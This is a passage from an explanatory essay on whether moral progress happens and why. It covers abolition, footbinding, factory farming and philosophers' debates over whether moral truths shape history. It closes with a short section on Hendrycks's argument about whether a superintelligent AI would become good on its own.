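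Anderson's explanation fits the period after abolition better. Brown says that the British campaigners did not ask enslaved people what they wanted, and that nearly all the campaigners expected freed people to go on working much as before. Anderson's *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) describes how freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States challenged the terms they were expected to work under, and so influenced what others understood freedom to mean.

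Contention can also make people's views worse, as fascist movements did. Anderson answers that biases are more likely to be corrected when everyone a practice affects can take part in judging it. A movement that silences its victims fails this test. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she argues that if a change came about through learning or discovery, we have reason to think it was progress. That would help address Yudkowsky's worry that people call any change progress if it led to their own opinions. But people could still disagree about what counts as learning, and a process that includes everyone can still end in a mistake.

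The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams agrees that movements can teach people about morality, arguing in *Making Space for Justice* that movements from abolitionism to Black Lives Matter have been sources of moral inquiry as well as political change. She also argues that people can be confident that working for moral change has a point only if they believe that moral progress is possible and that some may already have happened. As with Kant's claim about duty, they don't have to believe that progress is likely.

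Some abolitionists acted for less hopeful reasons. The first Quakers to give up their slaves wanted to keep their own community pure, which a person could do while believing, as Smith did, that slavery would never end. Moody-Adams's claim is more convincing about those who organised petitions for decades, because there is little point in petitioning a parliament that can never be persuaded. But their hope isn't evidence that they were bound to succeed, since people have also worked hopefully for causes that failed.

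### Footbinding

For almost a thousand years, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet to keep them small, leaving the girls partly disabled for life. The custom then disappeared in less than a century. As with slavery, people had long thought it wrong. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that moral arguments did not end it until Chinese people came to see it as a source of national shame.

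The political scientist Gerry Mackie explains why disapproval was not enough to end footbinding. Families bound their daughters' feet because they thought it necessary for a good marriage. A family that stopped on its own would have spared its daughter great pain but might have left her without a husband. Reformers therefore set up associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. If enough families in a district joined, their daughters could marry other members' sons. These families only had to change together. They did not need to meet repeatedly or punish anyone, unlike the villages in the trading example.

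The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates interviewed elderly women in Chinese villages about their childhoods and concluded that footbinding kept young girls sitting still at work such as spinning and weaving, which earned money for the household. In their account, families had less reason to bind their daughters' feet once cheap factory-made thread and cloth replaced this work.

If the pledges were decisive, footbinding should have stopped soonest where reformers were most active. If the economic explanation is right, it should have stopped when hand-spinning stopped paying, even in villages that no reformer visited. Both could be partly true, because families would find it easier to make the pledge once they no longer needed their daughters' work. If factory cloth was the main cause, the moral progress was largely a side effect. The end of the British slave trade is harder to explain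 that way, because Parliament banned the trade while it was still very profitable.

### Victims who cannot campaign

People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, according to the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization. Billions of these animals live in factory farms, which crowd large numbers of them indoors to produce meat, eggs and milk cheaply. If this treatment is as wrong as many philosophers think, it is one of the largest moral problems in the world, and its victims can do almost nothing to end it. They can struggle or try to escape, but they can't organise a revolt, publish an account of their lives or refuse to work until conditions improve.

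Arguments against killing animals are very old. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the Indian emperor Ashoka issued an edict against slaughtering animals in the third century BCE. Its author doubts that better arguments will end factory farming, and expects people to give it up only when plant-based meat tastes as good as farmed meat or meat grown from cells costs as little. MacAskill notes that cruelty to a dog or cat can cause public outrage in countries that allow factory farming, so this kind of inconsistency may not be enough to force a change either.

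A reader of the essay replied that economic conditions may limit which moral views people can act on while leaving them some choice within those limits. That fits British abolition, where manufacturers could oppose slavery at little cost but still had to decide to do it. Cheaper substitutes for animal products could make it easier to end factory farming. Some of the people developing them want to help animals and others want to make money, so the change could be partly deliberate and partly a side effect. But substitutes might leave a smaller industry for customers who prefer products from animals, just as machines might have left some people in slavery.

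Based on the British case, Kaufmann and Pape think countries are most likely to make large sacrifices for outsiders when the cause is part of a programme of reform at home. Campaigners against factory farming can similarly appeal to people's own interests, because factory farms can pollute rivers and encourage antibiotic-resistant bacteria. *Situated Knowledge and Situated Values* (Haslanger 2023) suggests that heavy use of steroids and antibiotics could eventually stop people from thinking of chicken as food. But a farm could solve those problems and still treat its animals badly.

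Anderson's remedy for moral blindness is also hard to apply to animals, because it depends on those affected making claims for themselves. Human campaigners can make claims for animals, but they may misunderstand what the animals need. Freed people in Jamaica could correct the abolitionists' idea of freedom, but a hen moved from a cage to a crowded barn can't tell anyone whether campaigners asked for the right thing. Researchers can still learn something by giving her a choice and watching where she goes.

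## Does injustice undermine itself?

Enslaved people in Haiti and Jamaica revolted because of what they suffered under slavery, and their revolts helped end it. Some naturalist moral realists see a general pattern in cases like this. If injustice consists in harming people in certain ways, and people tend to resist such harm, then injustice causes resistance and can help bring about its own end. Moral facts would then be one of the causes of moral progress, even if nature has no plan.

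### Railton on interests and unrest

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, tries to show how moral facts could have effects. He thinks we have reason to call something real if it exists whether or not anyone believes in it and can shape what we think and do. He begins with what is good for a single person.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he doesn't know it, and milk will make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances and no faults in his reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want clear fluids if he were back in Lonnie's position, so drinking them is in what Railton calls Lonnie's objective interest. Facts about Lonnie's body and situation make this true, and Lonnie-Plus only recognises it.

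Lonnie can learn about this interest without understanding it. He drinks the milk and feels worse, then happens to buy some 7-Up and feels better. After several trips like this, he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad. Railton thinks trial and error often brings people's wants closer to their interests. But he says this isn't guaranteed, and that people can go through life without noticing some of their most basic interests.

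To get from what is good for someone to what people ought to do, Railton points out that ordinary explanations already use the word "ought". For example, we might say that a roof collapsed under snow because the rafters ought to have been two inches by eight, but the builder used two by six. Here "ought" is short for a claim about what a roof needs to bear that much snow. This helps explain the collapse because snow brings down roofs that are too weak.

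Railton treats moral rightness as a similar standard for a whole society. The right arrangement is the one that would be rational if everyone's objective interests counted equally. Suppose a landowner and nine tenants share a well, and the landowner takes most of the water. He gains 20 and each tenant loses 5, so together the ten are 25 worse off. By Railton's standard this is wrong, even if all ten think it fair.

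A society that gives little weight to some group's interests risks unrest. Members of the group are likely to be dissatisfied even if everyone, including them, considers the society just. They may feel alienated, lose morale or stop respecting authority, and only later conclude that the society is unjust. Railton uses this to argue that injustice can explain events that people's beliefs about injustice cannot.

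If the group organises, it presses the society to give more weight to its interests, and the society's norms may move closer to Railton's standard. His examples include rebellions against feudalism and movements for religious freedom, the vote, civil rights and collective bargaining. The participants need not be trying to make society more moral. Railton notes that groups often rebel only when they lose some customary right, and that many want the old order back. Peasants who fight to recover their grazing land, for example, may end up with a say in government that their ancestors never had.

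Railton's theory predicts that some moral rules will come sooner than others. Almost anyone can rob or deceive almost anyone else, so nearly everyone gains from rules against violence, theft and broken promises. Rules against slavery, caste and the subordination of women protect the weak from the strong, so they should come later and be less secure. The history roughly fits, but this is only modest support, because Railton knew it when he wrote the theory. He calls his own account of the history "sketchy, one-sided, simple-minded".

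### Cohen on the end of slavery

Cohen (1997), in *The Arc of the Moral Universe*, applies this kind of explanation to slavery. He wrote the first draft for a symposium on moral realism in 1986, the year Railton's paper appeared. The philosopher Michael Blake summarises the argument in a 2012 review of Cohen's book *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*. It has roughly five steps:

1. Enslaved people have interests in material well-being, autonomy and dignity.
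2. Slavery is unjust because it is opposed to those interests.
3. For the same reason, enslaved people resisted it, and other people came to oppose it on moral grounds.
4. This resistance and moral opposition weakened slavery and helped to end it.
5. So the facts that made slavery unjust also helped to end it, and its injustice is part of the explanation of why it ended.

The history of abolition supports the claim that resistance weakened slavery. The revolt in Haiti destroyed slavery there by force, and the revolt in Jamaica pressured Parliament. Owners do not seem to have given up slavery because resistance made it unprofitable.

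Cohen's conclusion is modest. Slavery was unjust for thousands of years before anyone abolished it, so its injustice cannot by itself explain why abolition came in the nineteenth century rather than earlier. Injustice may explain why slavery was always vulnerable, but something else has to explain what triggered abolition. In Britain, according to Brown, the American Revolution was part of the trigger.

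*Moral Explanations* includes two historical claims among its examples of explanations that use moral terms. One is that the injustice of slavery contributed to its end. The other is that societies in general tend towards just institutions because those institutions are just. Cohen could be right about slavery even if the general claim is false. He is hopeful about the general claim too, but his hope depends on people making "the concerted effort" that justice requires.

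Blake is less hopeful, because people are good at persuading themselves that justice supports the arrangements they already have. Even people who are worse off under those arrangements can do this. Blake considers economic inequality in the United States unjust, yet many poorer Americans vote against policies that would reduce it. In a 2011 Gallup poll, most Americans did not regard income inequality as a moral problem in itself.

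Railton could reply that these voters do not yet want what is in their interests. But if unrest supports his theory and its absence does not count against it, the theory is hard to test. Railton accepts that he needs an account of when neglected groups will protest. He thinks historians and sociologists of revolt, such as Barrington Moore and Charles Tilly, have begun to provide one.

### Luco on moral facts as causes

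Luco (2019), in *How Moral Facts Cause Moral Progress*, argues that moral facts are a plausible cause of some progressive changes, and mentions abolition, democracy and gender equality. In his view, moral facts concern what impartially promotes well-being among people in a social dilemma, where each person gains by acting selfishly but everyone loses if they all do. The two trading villages described earlier face such a dilemma. Each would gain 3 a year instead of 1 if both stopped cheating, and this is a fact whatever they believe. If they notice that cheating keeps them both poor and agree to stop, that fact helps explain why they changed.

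Luco draws on research into the evolution of moral thinking and into mass political movements. He cites Nicolas Baumard and his colleagues, who argue that people evolved a sense of fairness because those who shared fairly were more likely to find partners. He also cites Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who argue that as people become more secure and better educated, they want more freedom, which helps bring about democracy. Such research could help explain why people object to unfair treatment and sometimes organise against it.

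Luco considers his hypothesis credible because it is compatible with this research. But the research is also compatible with the view that there are no moral facts and that people simply dislike being treated badly and act on that dislike. The research on choosing partners also applies poorly to slavery, because slaves could not leave a cruel master for a kinder one. And a slaveholder, unlike either village in the trading game, may have nothing to gain from a fairer rule.

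### Does "injustice" explain anything that suffering doesn't?

In 1977 the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that we don't need moral facts to explain what we observe. Suppose a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and judges that a proton has passed through. We have to mention the proton to explain why she saw the trail. Now suppose someone sees children set fire to a cat and judges that this is wrong. Harman thought that to explain this judgement, we need to mention only what the person saw and his moral attitudes, not whether burning the cat really is wrong.

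The same objection applies to Cohen. Whippings, hunger and the sale of children explain why slaves resisted and why many other people were horrified. This resistance and horror help explain why slavery ended. It is unclear whether the injustice of slavery explains anything further.

The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon replied with a test, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare quote. If an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would have been the same even if the assumption had been false. To apply the test to slavery, we ask what would have happened if slavery had been less bad. According to Peped's *Summary*, Sturgeon answers that the American antislavery movement would have grown more slowly. So he concludes that the badness of slavery is relevant after all.

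Sturgeon is probably right about the movement, but his test is too easy to pass. Suppose a bridge collapses under a lorry over the legal weight limit. If the lorry had been within the limit, it would have been lighter and the bridge would have held. The lorry's illegality therefore passes the test, although only its weight broke the bridge. Similarly, when we imagine a less unjust form of slavery, we imagine fewer whippings and fewer broken families, and those differences could explain why the movement would have grown more slowly.

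We can separate the two in the lorry's case by imagining that the council had raised the limit. The lorry would have been legal, and the bridge would still have collapsed. Harman's supporters might argue similarly that if slavery had been just as cruel but not unjust, people would surely have resisted just as much. But a naturalist like Railton can reply that this is impossible. If injustice consists in disregarding people's interests, slavery could not keep the disregard and lose the injustice, any more than a glass could keep its H₂O and lose its water.

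On this view, injustice and the disregard of people's interests are not rival explanations. Railton makes a similar point about chemical valence, which describes how atoms combine. Physicists can explain valence by the structure of atoms, but chemists can still use it to explain why substances react as they do.

This answers Harman only if injustice consists in disregarding people's interests, and Sturgeon's test cannot establish that. A moral anti-realist can accept all the causes Railton describes and still deny that any of them is a moral fact independent of people's attitudes. Slutsky (2001), in *Causally Inefficacious Moral Properties*, also doubts that moral properties cause anything. But this dispute has little bearing on how likely moral progress is, because the slaves' resistance had the same effects whether or not we count the injustice of slavery as a separate cause.

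It matters more whether people resist injustice in particular or resist any loss. Slaveholders fought abolition because it was against their interests. In the village with the well, suppose a new channel costs one tenant 20 but gives the other nine people 5 each. The village gains 25 overall, so the change is right by Railton's standard, but the tenant has a strong reason to resist it. Resistance therefore pushes a society towards justice only if people with a just complaint can apply more pressure than those who profit from the injustice.

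### What if the victims cannot resist?

Railton claims at most a tendency. He thinks that if nothing outside the process interferes, we might expect "an uneven secular [long-term] trend" towards including the interests of groups that can organise. In other circumstances, he thinks we should expect the opposite, even in the long run. He points out that plantation slavery in the Americas appeared late in history and lasted for hundreds of years.

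He also thinks societies learn less reliably than individuals do. Lonnie himself felt ill after drinking the milk, but when a society disregards a group's interests, that group suffers most, and the people who could change the rules may hardly notice.

Even people with a strong grievance may not revolt. Suppose a thousand slaves each value freedom at 100, and each expects to lose 10 through punishment if he joins a revolt. If everyone joins, the revolt has a 50 per cent chance of success, so each can expect to gain 50 and lose 10. But if each rebel adds equally to the chance of success, one more rebel raises it by only 0.05 percentage points, which is worth just 0.05 to him. A slave who thinks only of himself will stay out, and if they all do, there will be no revolt.

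Worse treatment does not solve this problem. Even if the slaves valued freedom ten times as much, joining would be worth only 0.5 to each of them, still far less than the 10 each would lose by joining. A revolt is more likely if people care about one another's freedom or think they have a duty to resist. So moral beliefs can help cause change even if the discontent began without them. Leaders can also help by persuading people that enough others will join.

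Rulers can make resistance even harder by keeping slaves apart, punishing rebels more severely or bringing children up to accept their place. Railton suggests that unjust societies may tend to develop means of repression, and that some may prosper by getting more work out of people at less cost. That wealth can then help pay for the soldiers and police who protect the unjust system.

Victims can also lose gains they have already made. Blake points out that many of slavery's worst features returned to the American South after federal troops withdrew and Jim Crow segregation took hold. Black Southerners still had the same interest in freedom and dignity, but they had lost much of their protection.

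A group can also use its power to help itself while harming a weaker one. Many white American trade unions, for example, won better conditions for their members while keeping Black workers out. Railton accepts that the pressures he describes can lead a society to exclude people it used to include. He points out that excluding them creates a new risk of unrest, but the newly excluded group may be too weak to act on its discontent. He therefore wants people to change the social arrangements that create large conflicts of interest and inequalities of power, so that acting morally is more often in people's interests.

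Railton gives children and future generations as examples of groups that cannot organise at all. He thinks people protect such groups only by coming to treat the groups' interests as part of their own, much as a person saves money for her own old age. Parents usually do this for their children. Far fewer people do it for strangers who will be born in three hundred years, and those strangers cannot pressure anyone to start.

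## Can moral truths that have no causal power still guide history?

On Railton's account, injustice can cause unrest even among people who have never thought about justice. Non-naturalist moral realists cannot say this, because they usually hold that moral facts cause nothing. For them, the wrongness of slavery is like the fact that 12 times 12 is 144. That fact causes nothing, but a builder who understands it will order the right number of tiles for a floor of 12 rows of 12. A moral truth could guide history in a similar way, but only if enough people understood it, persuaded others and did what it requires.

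### Singer and Nagel on moral discovery

Singer thinks people can see moral truths by reasoning. Suppose a woman believes that she should respect the interests of everyone in her tribe. She then notices that outsiders have interests too, and that belonging to another tribe makes no moral difference. She concludes that she should respect their interests as well. Singer argues that such reasoning has led people to care about a wider circle of others.

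Huemer objects that logic alone cannot show that tribe makes no moral difference, as Hopster (2019) reports in *Explaining historical moral convergence*. A man who thinks his own tribe simply matters more is not contradicting himself. Huemer concludes that the woman must have relied on an intuition. The claim seemed true to her when she thought about it, before she had any argument for it.

Hopster doubts that she needed any insight into an independent truth. People dislike being inconsistent, and this can be enough to change their minds. A dog lover who eats factory-farmed meat, for example, may struggle to explain why dog fighting is worse than factory farming. He may give up the meat, but he could also stop objecting to dog fights. Hopster accepts that such reasoning can make people either more or less inclusive, and thinks that other things, such as the experience of the world wars, influence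 which happens. If the wish for consistency can lead either way, Singer's argument works only if people can tell which of two consistent views is true.

Nagel, in *Moral Feelings Moral Reality and Moral Progress* (2023), describes two ways moral knowledge can grow. One is discovery, or learning something that was true all along, as chemists did when they found out what salt is made of. Nagel counts the wrongness of slavery as a discovery. He finds it hard to believe that the ancient Greeks could not have sensed "something sickening about slavery".

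The other is historical development, in which the moral truth itself is new. Nagel holds that a moral truth must rest on reasons that the people it applies to could grasp. He thinks the right to free expression, like freedom of religion, depends on modern ideas about the state. On his view, the right did not yet exist in earlier times, so people then did not overlook it.

Setiya (2023), in *Reflections of a Moral Realist*, asks why Nagel doesn't say instead that the right always existed and that earlier people had an excuse for missing it. If the right always existed, there was at least something for people to find. But if it came into existence only when people acquired the necessary concepts, it can't help explain why they acquired them. Other causes, such as new kinds of state, must have led people to those concepts, and could have led them to different ones or none.

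Nagel doesn't assume that people will keep what they have learned. According to the philosopher John Cottingham's review, *Thomas Nagel, Moral Feelings, Moral Reality, and Moral Progress*, Nagel thinks future generations might get so used to adding up benefits and harms that they no longer feel there are things one must not do to a person, whatever the benefits. Cottingham also complains that Nagel never explains what makes moral truths true. Nagel says that nothing does, and that they are "just true in themselves".

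### Could evolution have given us true moral beliefs?

Even if such truths exist, it is unclear how human beings could have come to know them. The best-known version of this problem is Sharon Street's argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), which Nagel took up in *Mind and Cosmos*. It is a debunking argument, meaning one that says we should not trust a belief because its causes are unconnected with its truth.

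Street starts by claiming that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Parents who felt they ought to look after their children left more surviving descendants than parents who didn't, so the feeling spread. She then asks realists whether natural selection's influence on our values is connected to the moral truth.

If natural selection shaped our moral beliefs with no connection to moral truth, those beliefs could be right only by coincidence. If there is a connection, natural selection must have favoured people who could detect moral truths. Street replies that science has a better explanation, which is that moral judgements helped our ancestors reproduce whether or not they were true. Non-naturalists have particular difficulty explaining how selection could have favoured detecting moral truths. Animals benefit from detecting predators because predators kill, but a fact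 that causes nothing cannot harm anyone who fails to notice it.

David Enoch, a non-naturalist, accepts that moral facts did not cause our moral beliefs but denies that a match between them would be a coincidence. Two clocks in different rooms can agree without affecting each other if the same person set them both. Philosophers call Enoch's answer a third-factor explanation because it relies on something connected to both the beliefs and the facts. He suggests that natural selection pushed our ancestors towards beliefs that helped them survive. Because survival is also good, beliefs that favour it will tend to be at least roughly true.

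The obvious objection is that Enoch relies on the moral belief that survival is good, which natural selection would have given us even if it were false. His defenders can answer that we can't check our most basic abilities without using them, just as we can't show that our senses are reliable without looking or listening at some point. This is a reasonable defence of moral knowledge in general, but it does little to explain moral progress. Natural selection gave much the same values to people who kept slaves and to people who abolished slavery, and beliefs that helped one group survive could include the belief that it was right to kill people in neighbouring groups.

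### Huemer's argument from the liberal trend

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer argues that moral progress is evidence against the debunkers. He says they cannot explain why attitudes on so many issues, from slavery to women's suffrage, have moved towards liberalism. By liberalism he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of individuals and opposes needless violence and coercion.

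Huemer argues that genetic change is too slow to explain moral progress. The United States ended its segregation laws in the 1960s, and no gene for racism died out in that decade. He also objects to the idea that people have genes that make them liberal when they are rich and safe, because aristocrats were both and spent much of history oppressing everyone else. That is a good objection to the claim that safety is enough to make people liberal, but Buchanan and Powell, whose theory is similar, don't make that claim.

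Historians can also explain each change separately. Lincoln, for example, freed most American slaves partly to help win a war. But Huemer thinks it would then be a remarkable coincidence for so many separate causes, in so many countries, to favour the same moral outlook.

His own explanation is that liberal values are true and people have gradually come to see this. He compares ethics with science. Early societies had very different ideas about the Earth. The ancient Egyptians, for example, thought it was the child of Sky and Moisture. Astronomers in Egypt and Japan now agree about how it formed. If people can discover moral truths, even unreliably, he would expect their moral views to differ widely at first and slowly converge too.

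Huemer thinks reformers bring about most moral progress. At any time, a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and can see some of their society's errors, though rarely all of them. In 1689, for example, John Locke argued for tolerating other religions, but not atheists. Once people had accepted Locke's view, it was easier for later reformers to go further. Huemer expects reformers to win these arguments more often than not, because they tend to be more rational than their opponents and to hold more influential positions.

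This lets him explain events by moral facts that cause nothing:

1. Human moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
3. So it was probable that people would eventually come to see slavery as seriously unjust.
4. People tend to abolish practices that they generally see as seriously unjust.
5. So it was probable that people would eventually abolish slavery.

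In this explanation, the injustice of slavery makes abolition predictable without causing it. The first step assumes that people can detect facts that have no effects on them. Huemer replies that mathematical facts have no effects either, yet we know many of them. This shows that a lack of causal power does not by itself rule out knowledge. But mathematicians can check one another's proofs and nearly always come to agree on whether a proof works. People who disagree about a moral intuition have no comparable test.

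Huemer's account of reformers is also too favourable to them, because educated people who want to change their society's morals can be influential and still be wrong. He himself quotes famous writers who praised war, including Nietzsche and the American historian Henry Adams, who thought that war could "purify as well as debase". Scientists and professors were prominent in the eugenics movement.

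### How strong would the pull of moral truth have to be?

Huemer says his account works even if genes and culture almost entirely determine almost everyone's moral beliefs, as long as they don't do so completely. A slight pull towards the truth can prevail, but it may take a very long time. Suppose that in each generation a society's view moves one step towards the truth with probability 0.55 and one step away with probability 0.45. After n generations, the pull will have moved the view 0.1n steps towards the truth on average, while chance will typically have moved it about √n steps in either direction. After eight generations, or about two centuries, the pull accounts for 0.8 steps and chance for about 2.8. The two are equal only after 100 generations, or about 2,500 years.

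Much of Huemer's evidence comes from the last two centuries, so a pull this weak would not explain it. A stronger pull might, but then we must explain why it had so little effect on slavery for thousands of years. Moral truths of the kind Huemer has in mind don't change, so something else must have changed, such as who could read, publish or vote. The calculation also assumes that errors are random. If self-interest and group loyalty push people away from the truth in every generation, a slight ability to see it may never overcome them.

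Huemer is confident about the future but doesn't claim certainty. He writes that "no doubt further progress will be forthcoming in future generations", but he describes the movement towards better values as a "systematic tendency", and in explaining abolition he claims only that it was probable. He also wrote that democracy "appears poised to take over the globe", but by the V-Dem Institute's measures the world has become less democratic since then.

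### Can the trend be explained without moral truth?

Hopster replies that the changes Huemer lists were not independent, so their agreement is less of a coincidence than it looks. Campaigners for women's rights borrowed arguments from campaigners against slavery and racism. Countries copied and pressured one another and negotiated common standards. For example, governments adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together in 1948, through the United Nations and in response to the Second World War. Many countries also became richer, healthier and more industrial in the same period, and similar conditions create similar problems, which people may solve with similar rules.

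Hopster also thinks his explanation fits the timing better, because people had criticised slavery long before anyone abolished it. He draws on the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who argues that campaigners could succeed only after wage labour had become a practical alternative. Huemer could accept this and say abolition required both the moral insight and the alternative, but then moral truth would explain less of what happened.

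Copying explains why societies changed together better than it explains why they became more liberal. Hopster admits this and attributes the liberal shift to other causes, including Europe's experience of Nazi rule and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Those events could have gone differently. If liberal states had lost the Second World War, the same pressure to conform might have spread very different values.

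In *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, Cofnas (2019) thinks the direction is less accidental, because most people in every society have a selfish reason to want liberal treatment. He argues that the trend is partly a return to an older way of life. According to anthropological research he cites, no known group of nomadic hunter-gatherers lets one adult man give direct orders to another, and men in these groups join together against anyone who tries to dominate them. Farming supported much larger populations, which needed leaders, and the leaders had armies that made it far harder for ordinary people to resist. People still disliked being bullied, and they often demanded better treatment when they had the power.

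One group's success could also encourage others. In 1780 Bett, an enslaved woman in Massachusetts later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard a public reading of the state's new constitution, which said that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Cofnas thinks we can explain what she did without assuming that slavery was objectively wrong, because she would have wanted to be free either way.

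The court, however, was not seeking its own freedom. Cofnas also uses empathy to explain why people with power give way, and he expects empathy to grow as life becomes safer and people see less violence. He argues that empathy evolved because helping relatives and people who might return the favour had reproductive benefits, so it doesn't track moral truth either. Some realists reply that empathy is how we detect moral truth, as when someone who feels for a slave comes to see that slavery is wrong. But they would need to explain why an ability that evolved for its reproductive benefits would also be a good guide to moral facts.

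Cofnas also thinks Huemer mistakes some practical improvements for changes in values. The murder rate in the United States has fallen by about half since the 1990s, and nobody thinks Americans used to mind murder less. A warrior of the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people known for frequent wars, told an anthropologist that his people were tired of fighting but could not trust their enemies. He already knew war was bad, but he needed a way to stop fighting without being attacked.

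Huemer's and Cofnas's accounts make somewhat different predictions about how we treat people who have no power over us. If liberalism spreads because people see that everyone is morally equal, their concern should extend beyond national borders. If it spreads mainly because people demand better treatment for themselves, concern should be strongest within their own society. Cofnas notes that the United States spends less than 1 per cent of its federal budget on foreign aid, and that in a 2017 poll 57 per cent of likely voters thought even this was too much, while 6 per cent thought it was too little. This fits his account better than Huemer's. Huemer can reply that people are still learning, as Locke was when he excluded atheists from toleration. But if every failure to be liberal counts as unfinished learning, Huemer's theory becomes very hard to test.

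Hopster and Cofnas can weaken Huemer's argument without disproving moral realism. Suppose someone starts out thinking that realism is as likely as not. If the liberal trend had an 80 per cent chance of happening given realism and a 20 per cent chance otherwise, learning of the trend should raise their confidence in realism from 50 to 80 per cent. If Hopster and Cofnas persuade them that the trend's chance without realism was more like 70 per cent, their confidence should rise only to about 53 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why Cofnas says that the trend alone supports neither side, and why anyone who thinks people can see moral truths will need other reasons.

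### What if morality is a matter of enlightened self-interest?

Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, agrees that Cofnas has defeated Huemer's argument for non-naturalism. But he points out that Cofnas assumes self-interest has nothing to do with moral truth, while some realists think moral truth consists in enlightened self-interest. On this view, which goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes, people ought to treat one another fairly because that is the best way to get what they want in the long run. If this view is right, people who become more liberal for selfish reasons are moving towards the moral truth.

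The philosopher David Gauthier, for example, argues that people who trade in a free market also harm one another through pollution and in other ways. Each would do better under an agreement to limit these harms, and people will freely accept an agreement only if it treats them fairly. Arvan, in his own theory, thinks that because people can't know what their future selves will want or need, it is too risky for them to break rules against theft, lying and violence. He suggests that historians and social scientists could test such theories by checking whether societies became more liberal in the ways the theories predict.

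Arvan's reply lets moral facts influence history by giving up the idea that they have no causal power. It also makes morality depend on what benefits people, and injustice can benefit some people for their whole lives. Arvan admits that this may be true of kings, tyrants and slaveholders, and that it raises the question of whether moral rules apply to everyone. He expects oppression to bring retaliation eventually, often after generations. But a slaveholder has no selfish reason to care about a revolt that will happen after he dies.

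### The contingentist dilemma

Leffler (2024), in *Contingency, sociality, and moral progress*, uses moral progress, which Huemer offered as evidence for non-naturalism, as evidence against it. His argument resembles Street's but depends less on evolution. He agrees with Huemer that moral views have changed too quickly for natural selection to explain the details, and thinks culture and psychology matter more. He calls an influence contingent if it does not reliably lead people to moral truths of the non-naturalist's kind. Examples include prejudice, the wish to agree with one's own group, and even careful reasoning that starts from whatever values a person already has. His "contingentist dilemma" runs as follows:

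1. Contingent influences shape our moral attitudes to a significant extent.
2. Either these influences are related to the non-naturalist's moral facts or they are not.
3. If they are not, they have almost certainly led our attitudes away from those facts.
4. If they are, they tend to give us knowledge of those facts, but this is unlikely to be so on any good explanation of moral progress.
5. So we do not know the non-naturalist's moral facts.
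6. If we do not know them, non-naturalism is false.
7. So non-naturalism is false.

Leffler defends the fourth step by comparing Huemer's explanation with those that social scientists might give. One such explanation is that trade makes people in different countries think better of one another, which makes war less likely. Researchers could test this by checking whether countries fight less after they begin to trade more. They can't use Huemer's theory to predict when or where a reformer will grasp a moral truth, and a reformer who is mistaken may feel as certain as one who is right. The theory also requires facts and a mental ability that social scientists don't otherwise need.

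Leffler thinks his version avoids Enoch's reply. All humans share one evolutionary history, so a single factor, such as the value of survival, might link evolved beliefs to moral truth. But cultures can make almost any moral view fashionable, and it is hard to think of one factor that would link all these cultural influences to the truth.

The third step is less secure than it looks. Huemer agrees that culture and bias shape most moral beliefs. He claims only that some people can sometimes see slightly past them, and Leffler's first step allows this. The sixth step is also open to doubt, because there could be moral truths that nobody knows. Leffler accepts that this is logically possible but says most non-naturalists would not want to give up moral knowledge. Even so, Leffler's comparison of explanations is a serious problem for Huemer, who relies on having the best explanation.

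Leffler assumes that there has been some moral progress, and thinks that views which tie morality more closely to human attitudes or to the natural world can explain it better than non-naturalism can. If he is right, non-naturalists lose their main historical evidence that moral truth has guided events.

### Could moral truth make progress certain?

If the non-naturalists are right and people can sometimes see moral truths, then moral reformers have a fixed target, and a society that kept correcting its mistakes might get closer to it. But a truth that causes nothing cannot make anyone look for it. If the Greeks could have seen that slavery was wrong, as Nagel believes, then people can overlook even an accessible moral truth for more than two thousand years. Nagel warns that we may be missing truths within our reach now because we are "too pig-headed, dishonest, or self-deceiving" to recognise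 them.

People can also see a moral truth and fail to act on it. George Washington supported the abolition of slavery in principle, yet he owned slaves until he died, and in his will he arranged for them to go free only after his wife's death. Philosophers disagree about whether a sincere moral belief always gives a person some motive to act, but even if it does, money or comfort can outweigh that motive. So non-naturalism does not guarantee moral progress, even if people have reliable moral intuitions.

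The tendency Huemer describes also depends on reformers being free to speak, and moral truth does nothing to protect them. In his example, if someone like Gandhi had led peaceful protests against Genghis Khan, the Khan would probably have had him executed. Huemer thinks British rulers were more restrained because they had a conscience. Rulers who had no conscience and could find and silence every critic could keep false moral beliefs in place for as long as they held power.

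## Would a sufficiently intelligent AI become good on its own?

Huemer expects moral progress to come mainly from reformers who can see slightly past the biases of their time. Some people have hoped that a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, would see much further and so become good without anyone working to make it so. Making it intelligent would then also achieve alignment, which means that the AI has the aims and values its makers or humanity would want it to have.

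Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, lists three premises behind this hope. Splitting the first of them in two gives an argument with four steps:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A sufficiently capable AI would discover them.
3. Believing them would move it to act on them.
4. Its acting on them would be good for people.

The argument needs all four steps, so small doubts about each one add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose someone thinks the first step is 70 per cent likely, and that each later step is 70 per cent likely if the steps before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. If she raises each figure to 90 per cent, the chance rises only to about 66 per cent. To be 90 per cent sure of the conclusion, she would have to be more than 97 per cent sure of every step.

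These figures only illustrate how uncertainty multiplies, since nobody knows the real probabilities. They also aren't estimates of the chance that AI will turn out well, because an AI could be good for other reasons, such as careful training. Hendrycks thinks that any or all of the premises could be true, but that betting humanity's future on all of them "would be folly".

### Can a very intelligent AI have bad goals?

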